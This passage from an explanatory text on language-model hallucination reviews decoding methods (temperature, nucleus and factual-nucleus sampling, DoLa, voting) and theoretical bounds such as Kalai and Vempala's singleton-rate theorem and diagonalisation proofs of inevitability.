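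Some weaker models are more sensitive to temperature. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02. But on one dataset, Falcon-7B, a small older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on similarity to the reference answers. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), every model's accuracy fell as temperature rose, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But that experiment tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise, and the results can't show how often a random draw would have corrected a wrong top answer.

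Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, reports a much larger test, using questions about documents in the prompt. Roig generated fictional documents from a database so that a program could check every answer. Some questions were about things that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times each. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42, and a higher temperature did better in the other 48.

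The last figure is weak evidence for Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination in most models. A higher temperature counted as better if any of three settings beat zero, so zero would come first only about a quarter of the time if temperature had no effect. It came first 47% of the time. The differences between temperatures were also small. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst models was 72. Even at temperature zero, the same model running on two servers of the same type had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%.

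*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which looks for ways to reduce hallucination in industrial settings, leaves temperature out of its remedies because lowering it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

### What low randomness costs

The most direct drawback is less variety. In the table above, two runs of plain sampling give different answers 70% of the time, while two runs of greedy decoding always give the same one. That consistency may be welcome when the question is about a birthday, but someone who asks for ten story ideas wants them to be different.

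Low randomness can also make the text worse. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that greedy decoding and beam search led GPT-2 to produce the same phrases repeatedly. People don't always choose the most probable word when they write, so the paper proposed nucleus sampling to keep that variety while excluding the very improbable words that produce nonsense.

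Roig found that some newer models, when given long documents, still went on generating text until they hit the length limit, most often at temperature 0. GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens of documents did this in 2.59% of responses at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens, the figures were 14% and 2%. According to Roig, greedy decoding cannot escape a repetition once it becomes the most probable continuation, whereas a random draw will eventually break the loop.

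Some companies now discourage or prevent developers from changing the settings that control how a model chooses words. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, and warns that a lower setting may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page states that the model ignores any custom temperature, top-k or top-p, and Google now describes all three settings as deprecated. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic has made the same change. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* list the removal of these settings among the main changes. Developers who use these models through such services can no longer switch to greedy decoding, whether or not it would improve accuracy.

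### Rules built for factuality

Some researchers have designed rules specifically to reduce false statements. In 2022, Lee, Ping and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, when the text could go in many directions, and more harm later, when the sentence has a subject and needs a fact about it. Their rule therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. At the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

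pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

and it returns to p when a new sentence begins. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth on. Lee and colleagues found fewer errors about named people, places and organisations than with ordinary nucleus sampling, and less repetition than with greedy decoding. The rule still draws on the model's final probabilities alone, so the limit from the four-candidate example applies to it. If a date has to come near the end of a sentence, the rule will usually pick the model's top guess, right or wrong.

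DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses information that the final probabilities leave out. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities. Chuang and colleagues also computed probabilities from an earlier layer, picking at each step the one that disagreed most with the last. They then scored each token by how much its probability had grown:

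score = log p_last − log p_early

The DoLa paper uses the capital of Washington State as an example. Seattle is easily associated with the state and is likely from the early layers onwards, while the probability of the right answer, Olympia, rises in the later layers. Suppose Seattle has a probability of 0.5 in both an early layer and the final layer, while Olympia goes from 0.05 to 0.4. Greedy decoding would choose Seattle, but DoLa chooses Olympia because its probability has grown eightfold. To avoid picking an absurd token whose probability has grown from almost nothing, DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.

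On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the scores of the LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points. That is a large gain for a change that needs no training, but the benchmark suits the method. In a misconception, a familiar association competes with a fact the model has also learned, much as Seattle competes with Olympia when the question is about Washington's capital. When the question is about an obscure person's birthday, no layer holds the answer, so the later layers have nothing to promote.

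Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the same subtraction with two models. It favours tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does, on the theory that both models have the same faults but the small model's are stronger. In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis found that the method improved LLaMA's performance on arithmetic word problems but slightly worsened its recall of facts. The worse recall counts against using the method to reduce hallucination, although both results, like DoLa's, come from models that are now several generations old.

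Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer a weaker one. This also worked by changing which tokens were chosen, but the stronger model supplied knowledge as well as a rule for choosing them.

### A vote among several draws

Another approach is to let the model answer several times and take the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this in 2022 as self-consistency, for questions that need written reasoning. The method samples many lines of reasoning from the model and counts only their final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model by 17.9 percentage points over a single greedy answer.

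A vote can beat greedy decoding because it counts whole answers. In the June and October example, October 9 would come up in about 36% of draws and each date in June in about 2%, so October 9 would easily get the most votes. In arithmetic, many lines of reasoning lead to the right total, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong totals. The draws have to vary for this to work, since greedy decoding would give the same answer every time.

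Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be the final one. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 70% of draws. The majority answer is right 84% of the time with five draws and 95% with fifteen. If the model gives the right answer in only 40% of draws, voting lowers its accuracy to 32% with five draws and 21% with fifteen. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, fifteen votes would raise average accuracy from 55% to just 58%.

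In the four-candidate example, a vote among many draws almost always returns A and is wrong 60% of the time, the same as greedy decoding. Agreement between the draws can still indicate the model's confidence, and a separate verifier may be able to pick a correct answer that is in the minority, but a vote only returns the most common answer.

### Errors of luck and errors that repeat

How much voting helps therefore depends on whether a model's errors change from draw to draw. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this by giving 18 current models 544 easy questions, six times each, at the default sampling settings and without tools. Over half the questions came with a picture. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants,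 and the researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved the original.

The first three columns of figures below are their results at the highest reasoning effort they tested for each model. The last column, calculated from those results, is the chance that after one draw has failed, three more draws on the same question will all fail.

| Model | One draw right | At least one of four right | All four right | After one failure, three more fail |
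|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | about 71% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | about 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | about 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | about 52% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, has almost no errors of luck left. When it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong again, so voting would barely improve its score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has far more to gain, since about half of its failures come on questions that it gets right at least once in the next three tries. (The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 include a small number of refusals.)

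Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires a model to get all four variants right on all four draws, or sixteen correct answers. The best score was 92.4%. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six draws, and the rest from questions that it failed only sometimes. Some of the occasional errors look like slips. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 failures.

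More reasoning removed many of the errors on text but few of those on images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

These proportions may not hold for invented facts. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as a miscount. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had failed at least once. In 8% of the wrong answers, the group closest to hallucinated facts, a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a famous riddle whose wording had changed.

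Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 draws. The other three variants had 11 failures in total. When models from several companies share a weakness, polling more of them is unlikely to help much.

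## Does better prediction make hallucinations disappear?

A rule for choosing words is limited by the probabilities it works with, so the next step is to try improving those probabilities. Pretraining already does this, and larger models trained on more text predict text better. If prediction became good enough, falsehoods might disappear without any special effort.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the reasoning behind this hope in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He was arguing that next-token prediction could take models past human ability, but the same reasoning applies to hallucination. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model can predict their writing well only if it captures something about those causes. As he put it, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." For example, a model can guess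 that a worked arithmetic problem will end in a short number, but it has to do the sum to predict which number.

### The two parts of the loss

Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises, splits into two parts:

L = H(p) + D(p‖p̂)

H(p) is the entropy of the real text, or how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. D(p‖p̂) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities p̂ are from the real ones p:

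D(p‖p̂) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / p̂(x))

It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose "My pet is a" continues with "cat" in half of real texts and with "dog" in the other half. The entropy of the next word is log 2, or 0.693. A model that gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.916, and the extra 0.223 is D, the model's divergence from the text. Training can remove the 0.223 but not the 0.693, because people own different pets. Minimising cross-entropy therefore amounts to minimising D, as Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

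Now suppose that the real text contains no falsehoods. At D = 0 the model writes falsehoods exactly as often as the text does, which is never. A small distance is nearly as good, because a model can put probability on falsehoods only by taking it away from true statements. If D is the distance for a single answer, then

error rate ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

If the distance D is 0.01, the error rate is at most 1%. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has D = log 365, and the formula gives a maximum error rate of 364/365, which is the model's actual error rate.

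So perfect prediction would eliminate hallucinations, at least for error-free text. But developers track the average loss over all tokens, and rare facts barely affect it. If one token in a thousand is an obscure date that the model has to guess, and it predicts every other token perfectly, the guesses add only 0.006 to the average.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a case where better prediction went with more errors. They trained GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles, once with ordinary training and once with a privacy method that adds noise so that no single passage has much influence. They had both versions write articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, the private version often predicted the real articles better, yet on average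 53.6% of its claims were supported, against 56.1% for the ordinary version. The gap is small and the training method is unusual, but the result shows that better average prediction doesn't guarantee more accurate claims.

Real training text also contains errors, and matching it perfectly means reproducing them. If 5% of the sentences on some subject repeat a myth, a model with D = 0 repeats it in 5% of its sentences on that subject, however well it captures the facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a lower bound on hallucination risk that stays above zero even with infinite data, as long as some fixed share of the data is wrong. Post-training can reduce these errors, particularly common misconceptions.

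### Facts that the training text leaves out

Even with error-free text, a model can reach D = 0 only if it knows every fact that people might write down, including those missing from its training data. For example, tomorrow's newspaper may carry an obituary with a birthday that has never appeared in print. Sutskever's argument doesn't help here, because a model can't infer a particular stranger's birthday from an understanding of people in general.

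The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, is a simple way to estimate how much is missing from a training set. Suppose a tiny training set holds ten statements about birthdays: four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three local councillors. The three statements about the councillors are singletons, so the singleton rate is 30%. The estimate is therefore that about 30% of future statements will be about someone who isn't in the training set.

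We can see why by hiding one of the ten statements and checking whether the other nine contain the same fact. They do if the hidden statement is about Einstein or Curie, but not if it is about a councillor, which happens in three cases out of ten. A statement added to nine others is therefore new about 30% of the time, and an eleventh should be new about as often. The estimate is rough with only ten statements, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements.

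The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. Three of the five people in the example appear once, but they account for only 30% of the statements.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to put a lower bound on hallucination. They made the conditions as favourable to the model as they could. Every training document is true and states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training text doesn't show whether an unseen one is true. One of their examples says that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna", but a whole sentence of this kind that it makes up will almost certainly be false.

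With at least 99% probability over possible training sets, their simplest bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. For something like lunches, H is so much larger than F that the third term is close to zero. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for whole statements are from how often those statements occur in real text. For each probability the model assigns, the measure compares that probability with the average frequency of all the statements that received it.

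Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of real statements are new. A calibrated model then has to put roughly 20% of its probability on statements that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The theorem concerns errors about facts that never appeared in the training data. It uses singletons, the facts that appeared exactly once, only to estimate how many facts never appeared. The bound would therefore hold even if a model remembered every singleton perfectly.

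A model can avoid these errors by repeating only statements from its training text. But it then gives zero probability to the new facts that make up 20% of real text, so its miscalibration is about 20% and the bound falls to zero.

Kalai and Vempala point out that the theorem gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, or on facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Academic paper titles should belong to the first group, because they appear in reference lists, on authors' websites and in several indexes, yet models were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model's limited storage could be one cause.

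The bound also assumes that every unseen statement has the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that without this assumption, the original argument gives no bound once the training set is large enough. They prove a version that needs neither this assumption nor calibration. If there are a thousand unseen statements for every true fact, with 95% probability at least 98% of the new statements a model makes are false. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements. Their result is less useful for predicting how many new statements a model will make. To convert it into a bound based on missing facts, they have to divide by the number of facts plus one, so the bound is close to zero in a world with millions of facts.

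### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

In 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI derived a more general bound by comparing two tasks: writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are real text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement x if it gives x a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

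err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. If A is the set of statements that the model accepts, δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to A as a whole and the share of real text that falls in A.

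The proof takes only a few steps. The model can fail the test by rejecting valid statements or by accepting errors. Since each type of item makes up half the test, doubling the misclassification rate gives

2 × err_iiv = (share of real text rejected) + (share of errors accepted)

Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of all errors. That covers the last term. For the other term, the model's total probability on rejected statements is within δ of the share of real text that it rejects. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and errors make up the rest.

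One person's unknown birthday can be used to check the bound. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the half of the test made up of valid answers wrong. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the true error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

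### Why pretraining makes δ small

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, so the bound can't hold it to a positive error rate. The term that lets it escape is δ, which is close to one for this model because real text rarely consists of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining works against a large δ. Imagine multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by a factor s, then rescaling so that the total is one again. The loss becomes

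L(s) = −p(A) log s + log(s × p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)) + constant

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). The size of that slope is δ. If a model gives its accepted statements a total probability of 70% while they make up 60% of real text, lowering them a little reduces the loss. Training can keep improving the model in this way until the two shares agree.

This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems safe for a large network. A small δ guarantees little, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have δ = 0 without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The argument also covers only training that minimises cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning has a different target and can leave δ large. In principle, that allows an assistant to make fewer errors than its base model.

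### Errors that a better model removes

The same inequality covers errors caused by a weak model rather than by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from only the two before it. The correct ending for "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and for the same sentence about a man it is "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each. Any trigram model therefore gets at least half of these wrong, whatever its training data. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error because the first word shows which ending is right.

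Sutskever's argument works for errors in grammar, spelling and arithmetic. Unlike birthdays, these follow patterns, and a model that learns the patterns stops making the errors. DeepSeek-V3's failures at counting letters seem to be of this kind too, since DeepSeek-R1 avoided them by spelling out the word.

### A bound for birthdays

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn the general inequality into one that uses only countable quantities. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a fixed set, and the training text may also answer it with "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

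err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, N = 10⁸ and δ = 0.01, the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 10⁸ is 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. The bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0.01, so at least about 17% of the model's responses are wrong dates.

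| Training examples | Singleton rate 5% | Singleton rate 20% | Singleton rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | no bound | 7% | 37% |
| 10⁸ | 2% | 17% | 47% |
| 10¹⁰ | 3% | 18% | 48% |

More examples bring the bound closer to the singleton rate because they make the estimate of missing facts more precise. This doesn't mean a larger training set causes more errors.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible. They describe an algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate on the same example would be at most about 20.1%. Both figures apply when questions are asked as often as they come up in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about famous people will see fewer errors, while a genealogist asking about obscure people may see far more.

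The singleton rate excludes examples answered with "I don't know". Many such answers in the training text would therefore lower both the rate and the bound, but ordinary text contains few of them.

### Testing the theorem

Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these predictions by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model chooses each item based only on the one before it, so it can easily attach one film's director to another film's cast. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

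The theorem would put that last figure near 100% for a calibrated model. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and the models were less well calibrated at high singleton rates. But it does mean that the singleton rate alone predicts the actual error rate poorly. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship between the two rates varied a good deal across kinds of model, and they claim only its general direction.

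They then trained four small transformer models on invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. By changing how often biographies were repeated, they produced training sets with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer false statements, and also to faster learning.

One experiment deliberately made T5-Small less calibrated by repeating a randomly chosen 5% of its training examples ten times during the last third of training. The training data had a singleton rate of about 28%. The repetition reduced the rate of false statements by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed at about the level it had reached before. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the rate of false statements stayed higher.

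The 40% figure may not carry over to chatbots, because T5 models have a separate component for reading their input, while GPT-2 and most chatbots use a single network that reads from left to right. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased it. Repeating them both early and late had little effect in any of the four models.

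The error measure is another limitation. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models wrote freely, and they warn that a model can lower that count by writing more often about the repeated biographies. This doesn't help someone who asks about a particular person, because the question fixes the subject. The experiment confirms that miscalibration can lower the error rate, as the theorem allows, but miscalibration doesn't teach the model the facts it lacks.

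### What a larger model can store

A larger model can hold more facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which the models could only memorise, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A birthday takes 8.5 bits, since there are 365 possibilities. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could hold over 400 million birthdays if it stored nothing else and the names took no space.

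But capacity helps little unless the model sees each fact often enough to learn it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with made-up biographies. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Most obscure facts appear far less often than that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters with 100 passes through the data.

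Basareh and colleagues think such estimates understate what models can do, because the earlier studies stopped training too soon or tuned it too little. They gave one-layer models up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, on sets of up to 49,920 random facts. The width a model needed for perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But that growth rate leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for every name, which grew along with the set of facts, and no developer could show a model every sentence on the web 40,000 times. Still, the result suggests that limited storage may be less of an obstacle than limited exposure to each fact.

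Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured both effects on academic references, the case that had puzzled Kalai and Vempala. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system compared each reference with real publications and scored it from 0 to 1. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted the formula

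quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within a single family of models when they fitted each family separately.

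In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher, while models across all families scored about 0.08 higher on a topic with ten times as many publications. By those figures, a model needs roughly ten times the parameters to do as well on a topic with a thousandth as many publications. The number of publications is only a rough proxy for what was in the training text. The prompt also required ten references and ruled out commentary, so the scores reflect what models can recall when they have to answer and don't measure how often they would otherwise have declined.

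This partly explains the invented references. A small model may fail to retain a paper's title even if the title appears several times in the training text and the singleton bound therefore doesn't apply. A larger model trained on the same text can fix that kind of error, but not the errors that Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers, because the singleton rate depends on the text, not the model's size.

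### The long tail

Collecting more text does lower the singleton rate, but slowly, because a few subjects account for much of what people write and a very long tail of others comes up rarely. Kalai and Vempala note that in distributions like this, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. The singleton rate divides by the number of examples instead, so it does fall. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1, the singleton rate shrinks in proportion to

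N^(1/a − 1)

Smith and colleagues measured a = 1.23 for concepts in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. If facts in general followed the same curve, each tenfold increase in text would multiply the singleton rate by 0.65. A rate of 20% would fall to 13% with ten times the text, 8.5% with a hundred times and 5.5% with a thousand times.

That calculation assumes the new text resembles the old. Developers who have already used the best-known sources may have to turn to more obscure ones, which cover new subjects. They also remove duplicate pages, which reduces the repetition that helps a model learn a fact. And some questions have no available answer, so OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason.

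### Several answers, or several wordings

The birthday bound assumes one correct answer and one way to write it, but many questions have more than one correct answer, which weakens the bound. If a question asks for a person born in October, about one name in twelve is correct. The ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is then about 1/11, which lowers the bound by nine percentage points. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so the ratio is one and the general inequality gives no bound at all. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that omits the terms for calibration and for the number of answers.

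The same date can be written in several ways, so a model can be well calibrated on strings without being well calibrated on facts. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by defining calibration for the information in a text. The 2025 theorem instead assumes a fixed format, as in the prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3 for a day and month. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when several wordings are allowed, but they don't prove it.

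### Facts with a partial pattern

The assumption that facts have no pattern matters more, because most facts are more predictable than a birthday and less predictable than a sum. A model that has never read about a novelist may still guess from her name and publisher that she writes in Portuguese. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns, which weaken their bound, but not for patterns that make an unseen statement very likely.

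Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend the theorem to cover this middle ground. They divide the statements a model hasn't seen into a small frontier, where the training data makes each candidate plausible without settling it, and a vast remainder where the original assumption still holds. If a share γ of what the model writes from the frontier is true, then it produces true and false statements there in the ratio

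γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = ½, each discovery on the frontier comes with one hallucination. Suppose a model puts 20% of its probability on unseen statements, and four fifths of that goes to the frontier. It produces true new statements 8% of the time and false ones about 12% of the time. Without any pattern, nearly all of the 20% would be false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas that would have given properties, and DNA changes that would produce a given level of gene activity. They counted a discovery only if the model's output exactly matched a result published after its training data ended. In both fields, training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries, and this was true for two families of open models. They argued that the size of the effect depends on calibration, and the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less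 well calibrated. The remedy Miao and Kearns tried lowers the chance of saying anything new, so it could remove some of a scientific model's correct predictions along with its false ones.

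## Is some hallucination mathematically unavoidable?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models and to facts with no pattern. Other researchers claim more broadly that no language model can ever stop hallucinating, whatever its design and however much data it learns from. Several proofs are relevant to this claim, but their definitions of hallucination differ.

### A truth built to contradict every model

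Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f that some computer program could calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one question. Any mismatch counts, even a blank reply.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues number all the models, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all the possible questions. They define f so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Here are the first three rows for yes-or-no questions, with the answers that f must differ from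 in bold.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, f | no | yes | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. If more than two answers are possible, f can be defined so that each model makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to question 10, for example, differ from all of the first ten models' answers. Model 10 is then wrong on question 10 and every later question.

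Xu and colleagues prove that for any model, there is some possible set of correct answers that it would fail to match. They construct that set from the models' own answers, and there is no reason to think that birthdays or chemical symbols follow such a rule. The proof therefore does not establish their conclusion that real models must hallucinate too, which they base on their formal world being part of the real one. It rules out a general problem solver, meaning a model that could learn any computable function from examples.

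They also name specific tasks that current models can't complete because the work grows too fast. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which means over a billion strings when n = 30. This limits deployed models, but it needn't lead to a falsehood, since a model can reply that the list is too long. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI count "I don't know" as a valid answer in their example of a request to decrypt a message.

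Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers questions from outside its training data never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count its refusals as errors. They also concede that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that can learn about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a database or a calculator.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never come up

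Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth that makes every computable model wrong on infinitely many questions. But they object that an infinite set of questions can have almost no probability. If people ask question number i with probability (1/2)ⁱ, for example, the infinitely many questions after the twentieth together come up about once in a million times.

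Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a training method can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whichever questions people tend to ask. The method needs enough examples, all with acceptable answers and drawn from the same distribution as the questions people later ask. The program memorises every example question with its answer, and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough examples, it has stored almost everything people ask.

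The number of examples needed can be enormous. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible strings of 17 characters, the length of "What is language?". That is about 700 billion strings for every token in the Dolma collection. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. With too few examples, every method has some combination of truth and questions on which it is wrong at least half the time on average. The researchers don't think real models need so much data, because real language has structure that a worst-case truth lacks.

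This answers the argument from computability, but it doesn't show that hallucination is negligible in practice. Majumdar notes that diagonal proofs show that failures exist, but not how many to expect. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem does address the rate, but it gives a low rate only when the training data covers nearly everything people ask. Kalai and Vempala's bound also depends on how much the training data leaves out.

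Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination whenever it isn't an acceptable answer. If a hallucination is instead defined as a plausible falsehood, the memorising program never hallucinates, even with very little data. Extra examples only reduce the number of questions it leaves blank.

### Valid text from examples alone

A third line of work concerns whether an algorithm can learn from valid examples alone to produce only valid text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements on some subject. An adversary secretly picks one language from a numbered list, which may be infinite, and shows the algorithm its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string, and it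 never learns whether that string was valid. A string outside the chosen language corresponds to a hallucination. The algorithm succeeds if it makes no more errors after some finite point.

In 1967 Mark Gold showed that in general an algorithm can't work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every list of this kind, it can still learn to produce valid strings. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises their method. The algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and produces a string from the smallest one it has considered. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently. From then on, the smallest candidate is the true language or a part of it, so every new string is valid.

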